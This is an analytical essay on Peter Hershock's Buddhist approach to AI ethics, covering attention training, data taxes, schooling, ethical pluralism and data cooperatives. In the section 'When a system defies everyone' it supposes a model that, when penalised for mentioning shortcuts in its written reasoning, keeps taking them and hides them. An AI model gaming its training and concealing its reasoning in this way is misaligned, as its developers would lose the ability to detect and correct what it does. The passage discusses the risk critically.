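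He has since changed his emphasis. In an abstract for a conference that American University held on 23 October 2025, Hershock calls both AI's benefits and the existential risks of artificial superintelligence undeniable, but he gives no probability or date for the risks. He has not become a pessimist, though. In the Shanghai essay, he writes warmly of speakers who expected artificial general intelligence soon and hoped for a creative partnership with it, and he contrasts their attitude with a "doomsayer scenario". The Contemplative Sciences Center's *AI, Agency, and Alignment*, an undated notice of another talk, presents his position as a "middle path" between optimists and pessimists.

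Hershock's 2020 account of what machines could do is badly out of date. He wrote that they explored their surroundings very fast, but from a perspective that was "extraordinarily narrow" and fixed in advance. That was a reasonable description of a program that sorts photographs, but it does not fit the general-purpose models of late 2026, which can write software, work through a mathematical proof and translate a letter in the same conversation. He did see that the underlying methods were flexible and had almost unlimited uses, but he did not expect one system to have so many of them so soon.

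The mistake matters because much of his early case for addressing the ethical singularity first was that it would come "long before" superintelligence. If both might arrive within the same two decades, he needs another reason for putting it first.

Hershock also told The Good Robot Podcast in 2023 that machines already have cognitive consciousness, the sixth of eight kinds in his Yogācāra scheme. The first five belong to the senses, and the sixth combines what the senses deliver into objects. He said machines have it because they find patterns across images, sounds and the statistics of the internet. But he added that "there's nobody there", and compared them to a sleeper whose brain sorts through the day's events and learns from them without anyone doing the learning.

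He then suggested that machines may in effect be dreaming, "enslaved" or "indentured" in surroundings that people have built for human purposes. This is hard to reconcile with what he had just said, since a machine can't be enslaved if nobody is there. But he left the question of self-awareness open. He described Chinese robots that could pick themselves out from identical robots in a mirrored room, and he wasn't sure whether they were self-aware or only simulating it.

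Whether an AI is conscious matters less for alignment than it might seem, since a chess program blocks its opponent's plans without being conscious.

### When a system defies everyone

The strongest objection to Hershock's priorities is that nobody has solved the technical problem he wants to look beyond. A system that works against the intentions of its makers and users is dangerous even if everyone agrees about values. He could set this danger aside in 2023 because he believed that AI systems "will only do what we set up for them to do". He thought their objective functions, the mathematical targets that training pushes them towards, would determine what they produced.

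But a target can fail to capture what its designers meant. Suppose a company wants to stop a model from taking shortcuts, and penalises it whenever its written reasoning mentions one. The model may learn to keep taking shortcuts without mentioning them. In one sense it would be doing what the company had set it up to do, since the training penalised only the mention, but it would not be doing what the company wanted. No conflict of human values explains that difference.

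Failures of this kind may also outlast ordinary bugs, because a model that has learned to hide its shortcuts might hide them better as it becomes more competent. The online essay *Alignment is not all you need* describes the view that malfunctions will largely resolve themselves as AI systems become more competent, but it calls misalignment "tough" and notes that people have been working on it for years.

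Hershock's writings suggest a reply. He calls preventing accidents and misuse important, and in 2025 he says only that solving the technical problem "will not be enough". He could also ask why companies build systems they can't fully check. They want safety, but they also want revenue and a lead over their rivals, and that conflict is a predicament by his definition. An independent evaluator might estimate the risk from a model, but the estimate couldn't settle how much risk the public should bear for better medicine or cheaper software. However, this reply explains only why companies hurry. A laboratory with no rivals or shareholders would still have to find out whether its training had worked.

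In the Shanghai essay he describes alignment differently, as guiding and correcting an AI somewhat as people raise a child. He contrasts this with coding fixed moral rules into a machine, but the contrast is out of date, since developers of large models already rely heavily on examples and feedback. His approach also has the same difficulty about penalties, because a child whose parents punish her for confessing may learn to stop confessing.

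He now wants AI to emulate "human moral sensibilities", which also fits uneasily with his earlier warning. In 2022 he called AI that embodies human values "a profoundly frightening prospect", citing genocide and nuclear weapons. He can reconcile the two through his distinction between the human and the humane, his word for the better conduct people are capable of. But someone would still have to choose which conduct AI should copy, and people disagree about that.

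Others who take the technical problem seriously share this worry. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, write that humanity's moral record suggests aligning AI with human preferences could as easily cause a catastrophe as prevent one, and that it isn't obvious what to align it with instead. *Why ASI Alignment Is Hard*, an overview of the difficulties with artificial superintelligence, distinguishes the problem that people don't always say what they mean from the problem that the things they want conflict. The second is very close to Hershock's predicament. But in the overview, the conflict leaves the machine with impossible questions to answer, while Hershock wants people to answer them.

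The dangers of the technical problem and Hershock's predicament add up. Agreement about values is useless if an AI ignores its instructions, while an AI that follows them perfectly gives each side in a conflict a stronger weapon. Technical progress could even make the predicament more pressing, because a government that wants to watch its citizens more closely will get more from a reliable system than an erratic one.

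They do compete for money, time and talent, and Hershock took a side in 2020 when he called superintelligence the wrong concern. His recent work is less partisan. He helps lead the Buddhism & AI Initiative with Chris Scammell, who writes in *The Buddhism & AI Initiative* that he was recently chief operating officer of the AI safety company Conjecture. Religion News Service's *A new group of Buddhist technologists is working to shape the future* (2025) lists "AI governance and policy" and "awakening and alignment tech" among the areas Scammell hopes the initiative will affect.

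## What does he want people and governments to do?

Hershock wants people to train their attention and then act together to change the terms on which companies and governments use that attention. His main proposal for governments is a new human right over data. He puts personal practice first because he thinks people need attentive mastery to want reform and keep working for it.

### Training attention

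Buddhist texts distinguish attention that something catches (*ayoniśo manasikāra*) from attention that a person directs and sustains (*yoniśo manasikāra*). A diner who glances at a buzzing phone is showing the first kind, and one who keeps listening to a friend's bad news is showing the second. Hershock says the surface of things, especially whatever provokes craving, easily catches attention, whereas directed attention can improve people's relations with one another.

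In the AITEC Philosophy Podcast's *#7 Peter Hershock*, he offers a simple test, which is to count one's breaths from one to ten without thinking about anything else. He says he has never found anyone who could do it without having meditated. The word usually translated as "mindfulness" comes from a root meaning to remember, and much of the practice consists of remembering to return to the breath. This builds *samādhi*, or attentive mastery. Meditation should also bring an understanding of interdependence, and the moral clarity to see whether one's conduct is leading towards conflict or away from it.

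Mahāyāna Buddhist traditions describe a fuller training in six perfections: generosity, moral clarity, patience, valiant effort, attentive poise and wisdom. Their ideal is the bodhisattva, someone who has vowed to help free all beings from suffering. Hershock stresses that a bodhisattva has freedom within circumstances, not from them. A nurse on a short-staffed ward can't bring in more staff, but a very good one may notice which patient is frightened and find a way to sit with him. Hershock calls this skill responsive virtuosity.

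Translators usually render the Buddhist term *kuśala* as "wholesome" or "skilful", but in Richard and Hershock he says it works as a superlative, so merely good conduct counts as *akuśala*, its opposite. In his words, "Good is better than evil, but not good enough." He compares ethics to free improvisation, in which musicians have no score and play to make the music more interesting, not to reach the end.

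This is a strict reading, since early Buddhist texts often call ordinary generosity *kuśala*. It suits a musician who has already learned to play in tune. But much of morality consists of minimum standards, and people rely on these to stay fixed. A patient wants her doctor to keep getting better at breaking bad news, but she also wants him to ask for her consent every time. Hershock can accept fixed minimums as a starting point, but his musical comparison doesn't supply them.

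The training need not be Buddhist. He recommends learning an instrument, a sport or a new cuisine, though he thinks Buddhism and some other contemplative traditions add something by asking people to notice the quality of their attention. AI & Faith reports that he also wants parents to teach children to be present, through meditation, prayer or other means.

Hershock calls Buddhist practice an "attention vaccine". Like a vaccine, attention training may help the person who takes it, and it could protect others too if it spread widely enough to cut advertising revenue. But individual practice barely changes companies' incentives. A company whose income depends on how much time people spend on its products would still have good reason to look for whatever holds the attention of trained people, and it could concentrate on everyone else in the meantime. People with the least time to train, such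 as a parent with two jobs, would get the least protection.

Hershock largely agrees. He compares giving up social media to a fast, which may be useful for a while but can't be a way of life. He adds that people in parts of East Asia may even take a refusal to connect as an insult. He cites Dōgen, the Japanese Zen master, who moved his monastery to the mountains after people in the city complained that he let women and people of different classes meditate together. Hershock says Dōgen hoped the monks' intense practice would transform all of Japan.

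### Strikes and taxes

A hunger striker goes without food, as any faster does, but attaches demands. Hershock proposes "connectivity strikes" on the same model. He suggests that the world's 200 million or so college students stay off social media for a week and demand that the companies spend 10 per cent of their profits on the Millennium Development Goals, the United Nations' targets for reducing poverty, hunger and disease. (Those goals expired in 2015, and the Sustainable Development Goals replaced them.)

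A week-long student strike would reduce a platform's yearly use only slightly. Suppose a platform has 3 billion users and all 200 million students take part. They make up one user in fifteen, and a week is about a fiftieth of a year, so the platform loses roughly 0.13 per cent of a year's use. A company facing a demand for a tenth of its profits would probably wait for the week to end. Students could do more damage by staying away until they won, but Hershock admits that people tire of strikes.

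He also argues that the public has leverage because AI systems cannot improve without people's data. That leverage has weakened because developers now train models partly on text written by other models and on problems whose answers a computer can check, and a strike by social media users wouldn't interrupt either kind of training.

Hershock suggests taxing the extraction of data, which would last longer than a strike. The tax would pay for the damage done by capturing attention, which he compares to cutting down a forest because it destroys relationships that may not grow back. Companies would pay first, and perhaps heavy users too. He values attention at $5 an hour and says that 6 billion people who each spend six hours a day online give up something like $40 trillion a day, but those figures come to $180 billion a day.

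He wants the tax to apply to everything people do online, whatever the content. But he says that in the Philippines, social media keeps families together when members move abroad. A flat tax on data would make a grandmother's video call cost more than an angry post, because video uses far more data. A tax on advertising revenue would fall more directly on the business model he objects to and leave her call mostly untaxed.

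### Schools, and four conditions for better technology

In *Inequality, Social Cohesion and the Post-Pandemic Acceleration of Intelligent Technology* (2020), Hershock asks governments to keep commercial technology from taking over schools. He wrote the paper in May 2020, when the pandemic had moved nearly every American student online. Educational technology accounted for only 5 per cent of the world's education spending in 2018, or $157 billion, but forecasters expected spending on it to reach $420 billion by 2025. He thought governments short of tax revenue would find the savings promised by educational technology almost impossible to refuse.

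He objects that schools also socialise children. Most people learn at school to get along with others they did not choose, and attendance is compulsory, so society as a whole bears the risk if this goes wrong. He proposed hiring more teachers, making classes smaller, and having students divide their time between the classroom, the outdoors and community service. He noted that the American Department of Education had a budget of $66 billion, compared with $686 billion for defence and homeland security.

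He supports the warning with research on mirror neurons, brain cells that respond both when we act and when we see someone else act. He says asynchronous digital contact, such as watching a recording, fails to activate them fully and so weakens empathy. Scientists disagree about how much mirror neurons explain in humans. Even if he is right about recordings, a live video lesson is different because the teacher can see a child frown and respond.

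Hershock takes the Buddha as a model teacher because the Buddha improvised for each learner according to that person's needs, gifts and hopes. He doesn't propose a curriculum for virtue. This model makes his position on software more awkward than it looks, because an AI tutor can adapt to each pupil much more closely than a teacher with thirty of them. He needs to ask what the tutor adapts towards. A tutor that withholds the answer until a pupil has tried the problem is much closer to his ideal than one that keeps her happy.

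The four conditions for better technology in his January 2025 essay help here. He wants technology to:

- support intelligent human practices, instead of supplementing and eventually replacing them with "smart services";
- foster concentration and not distraction;
- promote freedom of attention and freedom of intention;
- create surroundings in which people can work at "appreciative and contributory virtuosity", which roughly means getting better at valuing others and at being of value to them.

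A school could use the first two conditions to choose software. It could test whether pupils' unaided writing improves after a term with the program, and count how often the program interrupts them. The other two conditions are hard to measure, and the conditions can conflict. Satellite navigation replaces the skill of finding one's way, which Hershock would count as a loss, but it lets a driver in a strange city concentrate on the traffic. He gives no rule for deciding which matters more, so someone must still judge each case.

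### An ecosystem of ethics

Hershock doesn't want the whole world to adopt one set of values for AI, even a Buddhist one. He argues that every ethical system has blind spots, and that building a system into technology may preserve them. He points out that Buddhists historically treated women as subordinate to men. Past generations would also have told us to burn more coal and to educate women for the home. If they could have written their morals into machines that shape how children grow up, later generations would have found those morals much harder to correct.

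His alternative is an "ethical ecosystem", which depends on a distinction between variety and diversity. Variety is a matter of number. Anyone can see it at a glance, and an organisation can require it. Diversity exists only when differences help those involved to flourish together. Hershock says that people in a diverse society differ *for* each other as well as *from* each other. A healthy ecosystem has diversity because its species depend on what the others do, while a zoo has only variety because its animals live side by side and do nothing for one another.

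Suppose a city is deciding whether care homes may use robots to bathe residents. If it asked a liberal, a Confucian and a Muslim scholar to write a page each and printed them in an appendix, it would have a zoo, with the views kept apart. In an ecosystem, the liberal's concern for consent might lead the Confucian to ask what a mother in the home wants, as well as what her children owe her. The Confucian might persuade the liberal that a resident who agrees to the robot because nobody visits has not had much of a choice. The Muslim scholar might ask about modesty, and the home might then let every resident choose who or what sees them undressed. The resulting rule would be better than any of the three would have written alone.

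The comparison with nature leaves out parasites and predators, and the fact that a species can die out while its ecosystem as a whole does well. Followers of different ethical traditions may also want to defeat each other. Unlike musicians, who can play on until everyone likes what they hear, legislators have to vote. When a council must decide whether to allow the robots at all, one side may lose, and the principle of mutual contribution doesn't help the council decide which side that should be.

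The best answer available to Hershock is probably a fair procedure, such as a vote that the losers can reopen in a few years. That would fit his idea of ethics as course correction. But he says we should seek "shared ground", to which different traditions contribute, rather than "common ground", on which they all agree. A binding rule seems to need a little common ground as well, because everyone would have to accept the procedure.

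### The New Great Game

His opposition to a single system also shapes his view of the rivalry between the United States and China. He told The Good Robot Podcast in 2023 that both countries were treating AI like the endgame in chess, which can finish only in checkmate or stalemate. In his account, China sees a chance to leave behind a "century of humiliation" by foreign powers and take its place as a leader. The United States sees another Sputnik, the Soviet satellite whose launch in 1957 made Americans fear they had fallen behind.

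Hershock thinks it would be bad if one side won or if the world split into national or regional blocs, which he calls "Balkanization". If one side won, whoever controlled the resulting global system would set its objectives, and the system would perpetuate the values behind them. If the world split, each bloc would lock in its own values. The world would have several systems, but people would have only one where they lived, which in his terms is variety without diversity.

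He also rejects the common view that the West values choice and the East values control. He argues that in both places, people give companies and states more control in return for easier choices. He is partly right, but he understates the difference between the two. An American who objects to a company's use of her data can sue it, complain to a newspaper or vote for someone who promises a new law. Hershock himself notes that the Chinese government has a legal right to all data produced in the country.

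### Data that stays where it is

Hershock's way out of the endgame is to take data away from both companies and states. As he describes it to The Good Robot Podcast, the scheme would work like this:

1. Everyone in the world has a human right to keep the data they produce. When someone searches the web or borrows a library book online, the record goes into an account that belongs to them, much as money goes into a savings account.
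2. They may place that data in any data cooperative they choose.
3. They have a vote on how the cooperative lets others use it.
4. A company or government that wants to learn from the data sends an algorithm to the cooperative, which decides whether to run it. The algorithm travels and the data stays put. He credits the idea of data cooperatives to Alex Pentland of MIT.

Governments and companies would then have to compete for permission by persuading people that their algorithms do some good. Hershock thinks this competition could benefit everyone. He says data makes this possible because, unlike oil, it doesn't run out with use, and each use produces more of it.

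His main example is war. He expects that many people would refuse to let armed forces use their data, especially for systems that act in milliseconds, before anyone can think. Suppose a cooperative has 10,000 members and 6,000 of them vote to refuse. If the majority decides, the other 4,000 can't share their data with their own country's army. But Hershock told the AITEC Philosophy Podcast that people who want only medical researchers to use their data could be sure of that. This suggests that each member decides individually, in which case the army would get the data of the 4,000.

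If 6,000 out of 10,000 people withheld their data, the other 4,000 records might still be nearly as useful to the army. If it wanted to know what share of a city's people leave home before six in the morning, data on all 10,000 would give an answer accurate to within about 1 percentage point. Data on the 4,000 would be accurate to within about 1.6 points, provided they were typical of the rest. The army would still know almost as much about people like the 6,000 who kept their records out.

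The data one person shares can also reveal things about people who never agreed to share it. Hershock calls personal data "digital DNA", a comparison that may be more apt than he intended. In 2018 police in California identified a serial killer through distant relatives who had put their own DNA on a genealogy website. A person's messages likewise include what her friends wrote to her, and her contact list includes their telephone numbers. If relations are more basic than individuals, as Hershock believes, much of a person's data also belongs to other people.

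He partly recognises this, calling the world's data a "relational commons" that should benefit all humanity and saying that "autonomy is a fiction". Yet his scheme begins with an individual's right to decide, much like the liberal view of attention that he and his co-authors criticised in 2025. To fit his philosophy better, the scheme would need to give people outside a cooperative some say when the cooperative's data reveals things about them.

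Information about members can also leak even when the data stays in one place. Suppose a cooperative lets an algorithm report only its members' average income. With 100 members, the average is $50,000. One member leaves, and the average for the remaining 99 is $49,800. Anyone who sees both averages can work out that the person who left earns $69,800. Cooperatives can guard against this by adding a little random error to each answer, but the answers become less accurate as privacy increases.

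The problem is greater when the visiting algorithm is a model that learns, because the data changes the model before it leaves the cooperative. Language models sometimes repeat parts of their training data word for word, including names and telephone numbers. If members later vote to withdraw permission, the cooperative can refuse to run the algorithm again, but the trained model has already left. A company might also get the members' permission to train a model to recognise how people walk, for research on Parkinson's disease, and then sell it to an army that wants to identify people from a drone. The members would need a contract covering later uses, and someone able to enforce it abroad.

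### How cooperatives have fared

Parts of the scheme already exist. Pentland's group at MIT helped to develop OPAL, short for "open algorithms", which tested sending algorithms to the data, using mobile phone records in Senegal and Colombia. Approved algorithms ran on the phone companies' own servers and sent back only statistics about groups. The companies kept the records, so the project tested the method of access but not public ownership.

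MIDATA, a Swiss cooperative founded in 2015, comes closer to what Hershock has in mind. It stores people's health data and lets them choose which research projects may use it. Salus Coop in Barcelona also collects health data for research. Medicine suits cooperatives because patients can see the point of the research and hospitals already have to ask for consent. No data cooperative has come close to the size of a large social media platform.

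The European Union's Data Governance Act, which has applied since September 2023, recognises data cooperatives that help members understand proposed uses of their data and negotiate terms. Like other data intermediaries under the Act, these cooperatives may not use the data they handle for their own purposes. According to the Act, people cannot waive their personal rights under European data protection law, so a majority of a cooperative's members could not simply sign away a reluctant member's rights. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making the Act's registration scheme for intermediaries voluntary, to reduce the burden on them.

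Legal recognition hasn't given cooperatives the bargaining power that Hershock's plan requires. He wants the cooperative to hold the data that companies need, so that they have to ask for it. European law gives people a right to a copy of their data. A woman who joins a cooperative can have Facebook send her posts and photographs to it, but Facebook keeps its own copy and continues to run its algorithms on it. She can make Facebook delete that copy by closing her account, if she is willing to lose touch with the people she knows there.
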